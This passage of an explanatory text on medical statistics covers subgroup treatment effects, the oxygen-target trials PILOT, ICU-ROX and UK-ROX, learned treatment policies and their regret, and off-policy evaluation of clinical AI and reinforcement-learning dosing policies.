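This pattern can't reveal harm by itself, because a drug that lowers everyone's risk by a quarter harms nobody. But if the drug's side effects also kill 2 in 100 patients regardless of risk, the high-risk patients gain 8 points overall and the low-risk patients lose 1. One reanalysis in the review was of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in people with cancer. The two thirds of patients at lowest risk of a clot got no benefit and had more bleeding. Sometimes the effect itself changes direction. In pooled trials of high-dose heparin for people in hospital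 with COVID-19, the average effect was close to zero, but the 60% of patients at lowest risk benefited and the 30% at highest risk appeared to do worse.

The difference between 87% and 32% exaggerates the advantage of risk models, because Selby and colleagues gave credit for testing few characteristics, having earlier evidence for them and avoiding cutoffs chosen from the data. A risk model does all of these almost by design. Selby and colleagues say that they expected risk models to score well and that two of the four reviewers had close ties to the PATH Statement. A risk model will also miss a group whose harm is unrelated to its baseline risk. In trials of steroids for pneumonia, the level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, strongly affected who benefited. The risk model left out this measure, and the effect model performed better in new data.

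For effect models, credibility ratings depended almost entirely on testing in a separate dataset. Only 10 of the 41 analyses used one, and the reviewers judged nine of those 10 credible. Of the 21 claims without such a test, they judged one credible. The scoring partly explains this contrast, since good performance in a separate dataset was usually enough to earn a credible rating. Researchers may also have left failed validations unpublished. Still, the unvalidated results were unstable. Two teams ran causal forests on the same two blood-pressure trials, and only one team found that effects varied. Two other teams studied the same trial of a blood thinner. One reported three characteristics that changed the effect, while the other used four algorithms and found none. In another analysis, changing the random number that started the algorithm changed the result.

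When a trial shows no overall effect, researchers are tempted to search for subgroups whose opposite effects cancel out. Of the 12 effect-model reports on such trials, 11 claimed to find variation in treatment effects. Selby and colleagues considered three of those claims credible, including one about oxygen.

### Oxygen targets in intensive care

Doctors must decide how much oxygen to give a patient on a ventilator, because too little can damage the organs and too much can damage the lungs. Martin and Grocott (2025), in *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, list 11 trials in adults that compared more oxygen with less, only three of which found a difference in their main outcome. They argue that the best amount probably differs from person to person, so benefits to some patients and harms to others cancel out in a trial's average. They point out that some people climb Everest without bottled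 oxygen while others can't reach base camp. This shows that healthy people vary widely in how well they tolerate thin air, but it is weak evidence about small adjustments to a ventilator. They also list simpler explanations for the trials that found no difference, including that the choice doesn't matter and that patients in the two arms often received similar amounts of oxygen.

In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) built a machine-learning model on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one American hospital, and tested it on the 965 patients of ICU-ROX, a trial in Australia and New Zealand. They chose the best of six algorithms by comparing them within PILOT. Neither trial had found an overall difference between lower and higher targets for oxygen in the blood. The model's predictions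 for individual ICU-ROX patients ranged from a 27-percentage-point reduction in the chance of dying within 28 days under the lower target to a 34-point increase. The researchers sorted these patients into thirds by predicted effect and looked at who had died.

| Patients for whom the model predicted | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
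| Benefit from the lower target | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 points (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | +0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Benefit from the higher target | 32.9% | 19.9% | +13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The effects in the three thirds fell in the order the model predicted, and a test for a difference between them gave a p-value of 0.02. The c-for-benefit was 0.55, which is respectable because the highest achievable value is low. This is much better evidence than most effect models have, because the test patients came from different hospitals in different countries. The evidence that the lower target harms one third of patients is stronger than the evidence that it benefits another, since only the last third's interval excludes zero.

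Buell and colleagues say that mortality would have been 6.4 points lower if every patient had received the target the model favored instead of one assigned at random. That figure is too high, because about half the patients had already received the favored target by chance. Going by the table, giving it to everyone would have lowered mortality from 30% to about 27%, or about 3 points. The 6.4 points match the gap between giving all patients the target the model favored for them and giving all patients the one it did not. Giving everyone the higher target would have led to mortality of about 29%, so the model's advantage over that simple rule is about 2 points. All of that advantage comes from the first row of the table, where the difference could easily be chance.

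When Buell and colleagues reversed the process, building the model on ICU-ROX and testing it on PILOT, it performed less well. They attribute this to having fewer patients to build it on. That is plausible, but the reversed test was also a second check on the finding, and it gave weaker support.

UK-ROX, a much larger trial that followed, randomly assigned 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 British intensive care units to a low oxygen target or to usual care. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35.4% died within 90 days with the low target and 34.9% with usual care. The adjusted difference was 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 2.0.

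A model that predicts opposite effects in different patients could be right even if the average effect is neutral, so the subgroup results are more relevant. The model tended to predict that patients with sepsis would do better with the higher oxygen target and patients with brain injuries with the lower one, but in UK-ROX the effect didn't differ significantly by diagnosis or severity of illness. The trial included 5,443 patients with sepsis, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points in that group. These results count against any simple rule based on diagnosis, but they are only indirect evidence about the model, which relied most heavily on blood pressure, heart rate, age and carbon dioxide in the blood. Average oxygen saturation was also similar in the two UK-ROX arms, at about 93% and 95%, which would have made differences between patients harder to detect.

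Researchers could settle much of this by applying the unchanged model to the UK-ROX patients, if the records contain the characteristics it needs. Each third would have about 5,500 patients, and the interval around each difference would shrink from about 10 points either way to about 2.5. An effect close to 13 points would then be clear. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of the model on UK-ROX or on Mega-ROX, a larger trial that has reached 40,000 patients in 14 countries, according to the research institute MRINZ.

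The Mega-ROX researchers also expected that the best oxygen target might depend on diagnosis, but they chose their groups beforehand. Their entry in the trial registry ANZCTR describes separate trials within the main one, each with its own hypothesis. The first with available results, the American College of Cardiology's *LOGICAL* (2026), covered 1,840 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Less oxygen did not improve their chances of surviving with good function. Brain injury from lack of oxygen is common after cardiac arrest, and half of the ICU-ROX patients admitted with such an injury were in the third of patients for whom the model predicted the lower target would be better. The LOGICAL result therefore makes those predictions slightly less likely to be correct, though the trial did not test the model either.

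*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* (2026) describes a similar reanalysis, which ranked patients from two sepsis trials by how much they seemed likely to benefit from a bundle of early treatments. In the lowest-ranked fifth of patients, 31% died with the bundle and 23% with usual care. In the highest-ranked fifth, 21% died with the bundle and 31% with usual care. The review calls this result intriguing but says it needs confirmation in new patients. The stroke results are a good reason to require the same of any such finding.

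### False alarms and missed harm

A search for subgroup harm can flag a group that isn't harmed or miss one that is. Which error is worse depends on how people use the result. Suppose an audit suggests that an AI system harms a tenth of a hospital's patients. If the finding is correct, those patients are losing 12 points, and if it is wrong, they are gaining 3 points like everyone else. Withdrawing the system from that group does more good than harm, on average, if the finding has more than a one-in-five chance of being correct, so the hospital shouldn't wait for 95% certainty.

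When an audit tests many subgroups, fewer than one in five of its alarms may be real. Suppose a hospital's audit covers 100 groups, only one of which the system harms, and each test detects real harm 80% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of unharmed groups. The audit will produce about five false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones, so any given alarm has about a 14% chance of being real. If the hospital repeats the test on new patients and gets the same result, the chance rises to about 72%. The hospital is therefore justified in quickly collecting more data on a group after a first alarm, and in withdrawing the system from that group if the new data produce a second.

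Acting on a wrong prediction does more harm when the treatment does a lot of good. Chen and colleagues warn that if a model wrongly predicts that a treatment will harm some patients, withholding it can leave them worse off than treating everyone would. If aspirin works equally well for everyone, a model that withheld it from 30% of stroke patients would leave about 4 more in every 1,000 dead or dependent. The same mistake with oxygen targets would do much less harm, since the model's choice doesn't matter if neither target is better for anyone.

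Missed harm is harder to guard against because nothing flags it. A search that finds no harm is evidence only against harms large enough for it to detect, and even the smallest of these can be surprisingly large. In the International Stroke Trial, a tenth of the held-out patients is about 600 people. If half of untreated patients have a bad outcome, a test on those 600 would miss an 8-percentage-point increase in bad outcomes about half the time. An audit that reports no subgroup harm should state the smallest harm it could have detected in the smallest group it examined.

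## Testing a policy that was itself learned from data

When an audit finds that a system harms a group, the hospital must decide how else to treat that group. Developers can also use an algorithm to make this decision, by having it learn from trial data whom to treat. They then have to estimate how well the learned policy will work on future patients and check whether a policy chosen for its average result harms any group.

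### The policy with the best average

The optimal policy gives each kind of person the action with the better expected outcome. With two actions, it treats people whose conditional effect, τ(X), is above zero and nobody else. Its value is

V* = E[m₀(X) + max(τ(X), 0)]

where m₀(X) is the expected outcome without treatment. If treatment has costs, the analyst subtracts them from the outcome first.

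Jin and Egami cite Murphy's 2003 work as a foundation for the idea's use in precision medicine. In *Efficient Policy Learning* (2017), Athey and Wager credit the economist Charles Manski's 2004 work with starting the search for policies with low *regret*, the gap between a policy's value and that of the best available policy.

"Available" matters because organizations often can't use just any policy. A paramedic may need a rule that fits on a card. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, proposed a method called empirical welfare maximization. The analyst specifies a class of acceptable policies, estimates the value of each from the data and picks the highest. In a randomized experiment with n people, the regret of the chosen policy is at most of the order

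√(VC/n)

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. A class that decides separately for each of 20 groups has a dimension of 20. A class that treats everyone above some age, with only the age left to choose, has a dimension of 1. Four times as many participants halve the bound, and Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

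Athey and Wager extended the result to records of past decisions, where each person's chance of treatment is unknown. Their method gives each person a doubly robust score, then looks for the policy that maximizes the total score of the people it treats minus the total score of everyone else. With enough data and good enough models, regret shrinks at the same rate.

These results are more encouraging than those from the stroke trials, where methods for estimating conditional effects mostly failed. A policy can be close to the best in its class even when those estimates are poor, because an error matters only if it changes who gets treated, and even then it does little harm if the true effect is near zero. But a policy with low regret can still be worse than the baseline if every policy in its class is.

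### Why a policy looks better on the data that chose it

Suppose a trial estimates a treatment's effect in each of several equal groups, with a standard error of 5 points. At a recovery rate of 70%, that takes about 340 patients per group. The learned policy treats only the groups where the estimate is above zero. If the true effect is zero in every group, about half the estimates will be positive by chance, and the policy will treat those groups. Counting untreated groups as zero, the average estimated gain over treating nobody is

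E[max(error, 0)] = 5/√(2π) ≈ 2 points

The true gain is zero. This false gain is larger than the 1.5-point increase in recovery that the hospital's AI system actually produced in the running example. The size of the error depends on how far the true effect is from zero.

| True effect in every group | Average estimated gain, same data | Average true gain of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 points | +0.4 | −0.8 |
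| 0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| +5 points | +5.4 | +4.2 |
| +15 points | +15.0 | +15.0 |

In the first row, the treatment harms every group, so the learned policy harms any group it mistakenly treats. Yet the policy's developer would, on average, see a small improvement.

Adding more groups of the same size makes the false gain look more certain without cancelling it, because every group contributes an error in the same direction. With 20 groups and no true effect, an analyst who treated the policy as fixed in advance would calculate a standard error of about 0.8 points for the overall gain. The false gain, typically about 2 points, would then look statistically significant in roughly four trials out of five. Having four times as many patients in each group would cut it to 1 point. Dividing a fixed number of patients into more groups increases the false gain at the same √(VC/n) rate as the regret bound,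 so a more flexible class of policies makes it harder to learn a good policy and easier to mistake a false gain for a real one.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary confidence interval depends on small errors in the data producing proportional errors in the answer, in both directions. The optimal value contains max(τ, 0), which has a kink at zero. When τ is well above zero, a one-point error in either direction moves the answer by one point. When τ is exactly zero, an upward error still moves the answer by the same amount, but a downward error leaves it unchanged.

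Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment*, prove that the standard theory fails whenever some kind of patient neither gains nor loses from treatment on average, unless those patients' outcomes don't vary at all, for example because they can't catch the disease. Luedtke and van der Laan regard zero effects as common in practice. For patients with zero effect, treating and not treating are equally good, so the learned policy may keep switching between the two from one sample to the next, however large the samples are.

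In one of their simulations, treatment raised the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 60% in a quarter of patients and made no difference to the rest. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate an interval, redraws the data at random many times and repeats the analysis on each redrawn set. With 1,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true optimal value only 77% of the time. In another simulation, where the effect was zero over a range of a continuous characteristic, they contained it 65% of the time.

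### Judging a policy on people who did not shape it

The simplest remedy is again to hold out some patients for the test. The policy is then fixed beforehand, so an ordinary confidence interval works for its value. However, Luedtke and van der Laan calculate that an interval from half the data is about 1.4 times as wide as one that uses nearly all of it. They warn that swapping the halves and averaging the two results to regain precision makes the usual interval invalid again, because each half helps choose the policy that the other half tests.

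One proposal is to go through the data in order. The analyst learns a policy from a first batch of patients and tests it on the next batch, then learns a new policy from both batches and tests it on the third, and so on. Each policy is therefore tested only on patients whose data weren't used to learn it. The final estimate is a weighted average of these tests, with less weight on the noisier ones. In simulations, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Bootstrap intervals matched that only when the resamples were smaller than the original dataset, which made the intervals 1.5 to 2 times as wide.

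The estimate depends somewhat on the order of the patients. In one simulation with 1,000 patients, about 6% of shuffles changed whether the interval contained the true value. Analysts should fix the order beforehand so that they can't try several and report the most flattering result. The estimate also tends to be slightly low, because the early policies learn from few patients, but in a safety test an underestimate is better than an overestimate.

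Luedtke and van der Laan mainly estimate the value of the unknown optimal policy. The lower bound of their interval is valid for that value even if the algorithm learns a poor policy, but the policy the hospital has learned may perform below that bound. The interval also covers the learned policy's value, but only if that value stabilizes quickly enough as data accumulate.

Jia, Imai and Li (2024), in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*, evaluate the policy that the organization will use. Their method, cramming, also learns from a growing number of batches. At each step, it measures how much the newest policy improves on the previous one, using all the batches it has not yet learned from. If the first policy beats the baseline by 1 point, the second beats the first by 0.4 and the third beats the second by 0.1, the estimated gain is the sum, 1.5 points. The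 early steps, where the policy changes most, have the most patients left for testing. The last step has none, so the method works only if the final batch barely changes the policy. Jia and colleagues provide a way to make any learning algorithm stable enough to meet this condition.

In simulations based on 77 different kinds of data, cramming cut the standard error by more than 40% compared with a simple split, about as much as tripling the number of test patients would. It also produced better policies, because they were learned from all the data. Cross-validation, the usual alternative, also reuses data efficiently, but it estimates how well an algorithm does on average across many training sets. A hospital deploys one policy learned from one training set, and that policy may perform worse than the average.

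The same methods can estimate a policy's effect within a group the analyst specifies in advance, but for a group containing a tenth of the patients, the standard error is about three times as large as for all patients.

### When maximizing the average harms a group

Suppose a policy can use every recorded characteristic, including group membership, without restriction. The optimal policy then picks the better action for each kind of patient, so each kind does at least as well as under any baseline that uses the same records. The same is true of the average over any recorded group, so the policy with the highest overall average also leaves no recorded group worse off.

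For example, if the hospital withholds the AI system from the harmed tenth of patients, the average gain rises from 1.5 points to 2.7 (0.9 × 3). The result changes when the policy has less information.

| What the policy may use | Policy with the best average | Average gain | Effect on the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | AI for the larger group only | +2.7 points | 0 |
| A marker shared by the smaller group and an equal number of other patients | AI for patients without the marker | +2.4 points | 0 |
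| A marker shared by the smaller group and half of the larger one | AI for everyone | +1.5 points | −12 points |
| Nothing relevant | AI for everyone | +1.5 points | −12 points |

Members of the smaller group lose four times as much from the AI as others gain, so a policy that maximizes the average outcome withholds the AI from marked patients only if more than a fifth of them belong to that group. In the third row, fewer than a fifth do, so even a policy learned from unlimited data would give marked patients the AI and harm the smaller group.

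Sometimes the hospital knows which group a patient belongs to but is not allowed to use that information to choose treatment. Athey and Wager give the example of fairness rules that allow a policy to depend on test scores or income but not on other recorded facts. A ban on using sex or race to choose treatment can therefore produce the case in the third or fourth row of the table. The hospital may still be able to detect the harm if it is allowed to use sex or race to test the policy.

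A simple rule can have the same effect even when the records are complete. Suppose a treatment raises recovery by 6 points in the youngest and oldest thirds of patients and lowers it by 4 points in the middle third. A policy limited to one age cutoff can't treat both the youngest and oldest thirds without also treating the middle. Its best option is to treat everyone, which raises recovery by about 2.7 points on average but still harms the middle third. With two cutoffs, it could treat only the youngest and oldest thirds, for an average gain of 4 points and no harm to any of the three groups.

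Fixed budgets cause harm in a different way. If a clinic has a fixed number of nurse visits and has been dividing them evenly, the policy with the best average outcome moves visits to the patients who benefit most, and the others lose visits that were helping them somewhat. Nobody is worse off than with no visits at all, but the patients who lose visits are worse off than they were under the even division.

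A learned policy can also optimize for the wrong outcome. If a hospital trains a policy to shorten stays, and early discharge shortens them in every group, the policy will discharge everyone early, even if it has full patient records. If patients who live alone then come back sicker, the policy has harmed them, but collecting more data on length of stay will not reveal the harm.

Even a flexible policy with the right outcome and complete records protects groups only if the algorithm learns it correctly. In a trial of 1,000 patients, about 100 would come from the hospital's smaller group. The AI's estimated effect on that group would have a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so a true loss of 12 points would look like a gain in about one trial in ten. In those trials, the learned policy would assign the AI to the whole group.

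Limiting a policy's regret also limits this kind of damage. When the class of policies is unrestricted, no kind of patient can do better than under the optimal policy, so regret, like a failure rate, can't be negative in any recorded group. The same ceiling therefore applies as for failure rates, and a policy with overall regret r has a regret of at most r/p in a group that makes up a share p of patients. Giving everyone in the hospital the AI has a regret of 2.7 − 1.5 = 1.2 points, which allows a loss of up to 12 points in a tenth of patients, and the smaller group does lose 12. If a policy were known to be within 0.3 points of the optimum, the loss couldn't exceed 3 points in any recorded group that makes up a tenth of patients.

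This ceiling is of limited use because few trials can measure regret to within a fraction of a point. The argument also depends on the baseline using only what is in the records, but a doctor may notice that a patient is frail when the records don't mention it. A policy that is optimal given the records can then do worse than the doctor it replaces.

### Keeping a new policy above the status quo

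Some researchers constrain the learning itself so that a new policy is unlikely to do worse than the existing one. This is difficult because existing policies are often fixed rules. If a tool has always flagged everyone who scores 4 or more, there are no records of what happens to people who score 5 and aren't flagged.

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a tool that scores people after arrest and recommends to judges whether and how to release them. The data came from a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A 2021 draft of the paper covers 1,891 first arrests. In 948 of them, chosen at random, the judge saw the tool's output. The experiment could therefore compare decisions made with and without the tool, but it never varied the tool's recommendations.

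The method begins with the cases where a candidate policy and the existing one agree, because the data already contain those outcomes. Where the two disagree, it assumes some structure, such as a limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar cases. That gives a range of possible values for each candidate, and the method picks the candidate whose lowest possible value is highest. Suppose the existing policy has a value of 70, one candidate's value is between 66 and 80, and another's is between 71 and 73. The method picks the second candidate, even though the first might be much better. If no candidate's lowest possible value is above 70, it keeps the existing policy.

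In Dane County, the method found a possible improvement to the flag that warns of a new violent crime. It raised the threshold from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. It did so when a violent crime was counted as 1 to 11 times as bad as flagging someone, and kept the old threshold when the ratio was higher. It also left unchanged the table that turns the scores into a bail recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the data are uninformative about several parts of the tool, so leaving a part unchanged is not evidence that it works well.

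The finding about the flag is useful because it holds across a wide range of views on how bad a violent crime is relative to a flag, but someone who considers the crime 20 times as bad would keep the existing rule. The finding also depends on an assumed structure that can't be fully checked using the old rule's records. An experiment that randomly varied the threshold for people scoring 4 or 5 would be a much stronger test.

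The method protects only the average, so a policy that is safe in this sense can still harm a group, as the draft acknowledges. The hospital's AI system would pass easily despite the smaller group's loss.

### Constraints for each group

The obvious fix is to apply the constraint to each group separately. Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, tried a strict version on health records. They sorted people into subgroups by their characteristics, without looking at outcomes, and then chose which subgroups to prioritize for hypothetical changes, such as moving out of obesity to reduce diabetes risk. One policy ranked subgroups by estimated benefit. A more cautious policy included a subgroup only if a lower bound on its benefit, adjusted for the number of subgroups, was above zero.

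The cautious version sometimes admitted nobody. On held-out people, Acharya and Yener found no statistically clear difference in average results between any of the subgroup policies they compared. Policies with similar averages could still prioritize different people, so comparing averages would not reveal who would miss out. The study used observational records and hypothetical interventions, so its results are more informative about the method than about obesity.

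A requirement to prove benefit is hard to meet for small groups. If a group gains 3 points from the hospital's AI, a trial would need about 3,500 patients from that group to distinguish a gain of that size from zero. The hospital could instead withhold the AI only where there is clear evidence of harm, and a 12-point loss would meet that standard with about 240 patients. Requiring proof of benefit makes sense where existing care is good and mistakes are hard to reverse. Where existing care is poor, this requirement can deny a group a real benefit for years simply because the group is small.

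Constraints can also fail because people respond to them. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) considers programs whose applicants can change their recorded characteristics to qualify. Some people whom the treatment harms on average may receive it, while others who would benefit may stay out because qualifying takes too much effort or money. If the effort or money required differs between groups, the same eligibility rule can serve one group much worse than another.

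To measure this, the paper proposes *group welfare regret*, the gap between how a group fares under the policy and how it would fare under its own ideal allocation. This standard is stricter than avoiding subgroup harm. If the hospital gave the AI to nobody, the larger group would have a regret of 3 points, even though no patient would be worse off than before. Giving it to everyone would reduce that regret to zero and raise the smaller group's from zero to 12.

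## Judging a new policy from records of past decisions

Most of the tests described so far need an experiment that assigns actions at random, but many organizations have only records of what their staff decided and what happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate the value of an untried policy. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the usual reason for using it, that a trial may be slow, expensive or unethical. The estimate depends on past cases in which staff happened to take the action the new policy would take. There may be thousands of those cases overall but only a few in a small group.

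### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

*Importance weighting* counts each past case more or less heavily depending on how well it matches the new policy. The weight is

w = π₁(A | X) / π₀(A | X)

where X is what the records contain about a person and A is the action that person received. The top is the probability that the new policy would choose that action, and the bottom is the probability that the past decision-makers chose it. The average of w × Y over all cases estimates the policy value.

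Suppose doctors gave a drug to 25 of 100 similar patients, 15 of those 25 recovered, and the new policy would give the drug to all 100. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.25, or 4, and each untreated patient gets zero. The estimated recovery rate is 4 × 15/100, or 60%. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This version, called weighted importance sampling, is usually less noisy. It is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the data grow.

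*Outcome modelling* fits a model, m(X, a), that predicts how a person with records X would fare under action a. The analyst then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This method uses no large weights, so the results look stable. But if doctors rarely took the new policy's action for some kind of patient, the prediction for those patients is mostly a guess based on other kinds of patient, and you can't tell this from the final average.

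The *doubly robust* scores that analysts use to check conditional effects in trials also work for policies. Each score is a prediction plus a weighted correction:

m(X, π₁(X)) + w × [Y − m(X, A)]

If the model is good, its errors are smaller than the outcomes, so weighting the errors adds less noise. But Taufiq points out that the method still uses the same weights and remains unreliable when the old and new policies differ a lot.

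### What the records have to contain

All three methods need *overlap*, which means that for every kind of case, the past decisions sometimes included the action the new policy would take. They also assume no unmeasured *confounding*, which means that nothing missing from the records affected both the past decisions and the outcome.

The confounding assumption often fails because doctors act on things they notice but don't record. If they give a drug mainly to patients who look sicker than their charts suggest, treated patients will do worse than untreated patients with the same charts. Each of the three methods will then make the drug look harmful, and collecting more records will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, says the assumption is "rarely true"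 because records leave out things like a clinician's overall impression of a patient.

Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* used 4,141 records of scheduled visits to evaluate policies for herbal prescriptions. Doctors had tended to intensify treatment for sicker patients, who also had the most room to improve. A model-based method estimated the value of always intensifying treatment at 0.864, compared with 0.063 for the doctors' own decisions. The study rejects this policy, even though it had the highest estimated average value, because it would give unnecessary medicine to patients whose disease was inactive.

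Records also become outdated. Bi and colleagues note that combining data from before and after a change in practice can bias the estimate of a policy's current value, while using only recent data makes the estimate noisier. The added noise is worse for small groups because they have fewer recent cases.

### A usable average with an unusable part

Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections wants to evaluate its AI system before using it, and has 10,000 past records. Doctors' decisions matched what the AI would have chosen for half of the 9,000 patients in the larger group and 5% of the 1,000 patients in the smaller group. Assume that chance decided which patients within each group got the matching decision.

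The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

| Patients | Records | Records that match the AI's choice | Weight of each match | Effective sample size | Estimated recovery with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,000 | 4,500 | 2 | 4,500 | 73% ± 1 |
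| Smaller group | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 58% ± 14 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 4,550 | 2 or 20 | about 2,630 | 71.5% ± 2 |

For everyone together, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 38,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/38,000, or about 2,630. An analyst who saw only the last row would see no reason to worry about the data. For the smaller group, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 72%, which includes the baseline recovery rate of 70%. The true loss is 12 percentage points, but an analysis of the smaller group would detect it only about 40% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the hospital would need roughly 28,000 records, compared with about 4,900 patients in a randomized trial.

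The pooled figure looks even better if overlap fails completely. If doctors never took the AI's action in the smaller group, all 1,000 of its records would have a weight of zero. Weighted importance sampling would then give the larger group's 73% as the recovery rate for everyone, and the effective sample size would rise from 2,630 to 4,500. Checking the average weight in each group catches this problem, because it should be close to 1 and would be zero in the smaller group.

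A common remedy for noisy estimates also disadvantages small groups. Taufiq describes methods that keep weights within a set range, which reduces noise but adds some bias. In this example, capping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 3,900, but only by halving the smaller group's influence. The estimated overall recovery rate would rise to 72.2%, and the smaller group's estimate would still depend on the same 50 patients.

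Some methods borrow information from similar cases. *Clustering Context in Off-Policy Evaluation* groups similar cases and is designed for situations where the old and new policies differ greatly. This helps when evaluating a small subgroup if its members respond like the other patients in their cluster, but it can hide harm if they don't. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that outcomes change smoothly between similar cases and replaces the single estimate with a range, which shows how much uncertainty remains.

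Confounding is likely to be worst where overlap is weakest. A doctor who gives a treatment to only one in twenty patients of a certain kind usually has a reason for choosing those patients, and the reason may not be in the records. The 50 matching patients could be unusual members of the smaller group, and then even the 14-point margin of error would be too narrow.

### Why the weights multiply

Many medical policies make a series of decisions, such as a new dose every few hours. The weight for a patient's whole stay is then the product of the weights for each decision:

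w = [π₁(A₁ | X₁) / π₀(A₁ | X₁)] × [π₁(A₂ | X₂) / π₀(A₂ | X₂)] × …

If doctors took the new policy's action half the time at each of 12 decisions, only one patient in 4,096 would have received the new policy's choice every time, and that patient would have a weight of 4,096. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues warn in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that the variance of their weighted estimates grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They add that this may be unavoidable unless the patient's current state captures everything relevant about the past.

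Researchers often use outcome modelling for this reason. The usual method for sequences of decisions is *fitted Q-evaluation*. It learns to predict the final outcome from the patient's condition and the last action, then works backwards, assuming at each step that the new policy makes all the later decisions. It produces an estimate no matter how few patients received the new policy's sequence of actions, but errors in predicting the later steps carry over into the earlier ones.

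### Reinforcement learning in intensive care

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. Its best-known use in intensive care is the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), which recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Its developers trained it on 17,083 patients, sorting each into one of 750 states every four hours, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. In *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022) cite it as an example of a policy that researchers judged by its estimated average performance, and warn that such a policy may be better for some patients and worse for others.

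Researchers still publish estimates of a new policy's performance based on past records. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their sepsis policy cut estimated mortality by 19.6% compared with the best competing method. That estimate does not come from patients treated under the policy.

A study of the sedative dexmedetomidine shows how much two methods' estimates can differ on the same records. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy to set the dose every six hours and estimated its value with both methods. A higher value means less delirium.

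| Method | AI policy (95% interval) | Clinicians (95% interval) | Random dosing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) | 0.137 (0.122 to 0.151) |
| Weighted importance sampling | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) | −0.111 (−0.420 to −0.027) |

The weighted estimate for the AI policy had an effective sample size of 3.33, out of 2,531 admissions. This is to be expected with about 17 decisions per admission, because a policy that agreed with the clinicians 70% of the time would match them at all 17 decisions in only about 6 admissions. The policy's combined score was negative even though four of the study's five test sets gave it a positive score, so a handful of patients largely determined the result.

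The weighted estimate is too uncertain to show that the policy is worse than the clinicians, but the fitted estimate isn't trustworthy either. It gives random dosing a higher score than the clinicians. It also appears to score the clinicians far too low. Their own decisions produced the records, so their weighted score of 0.283 needs no model and should be close to the average outcome their patients actually had. Their fitted score is 0.33 lower, a gap three-quarters the size of the 0.44 advantage that the fitted estimate finds for the AI policy. The narrow intervals around the fitted scores reflect only sampling error, not mistakes in the model.

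Confounding could also explain some of the policy's apparent success. The policy recommends lower doses than clinicians gave. Clinicians gave an average of 0.236 micrograms per kilogram per hour to patients who developed delirium and 0.153 to those who didn't. If they raised the dose because a patient was becoming agitated, high doses would be associated with delirium without causing it.

Lee and colleagues cite results from a second set of 274 admissions, where both methods favored the policy, but the effective sample size there was 8. They call for further off-policy evaluation, but repeating it on the same records can't add patients who were treated as the policy recommends.

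### Vasopressin and steroids

A 2025 study, OVISS, used records of more than 14,000 patients to learn a policy for when to start vasopressin in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the policy would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. Norepinephrine is normally the first drug doctors give to raise blood pressure, so the lower dose means the policy recommended adding vasopressin earlier.

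*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) uses OVISS to teach clinicians how to read such studies. The projected odds ratio for death in OVISS was 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91), which Murray, Bauer and colleagues consider a larger benefit than expected. In randomized trials, the risk ratio for death with versus without vasopressin or similar drugs was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Because death is common in septic shock, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.90. This is within the trials' interval, so the trials don't contradict the projection, although it is optimistic.

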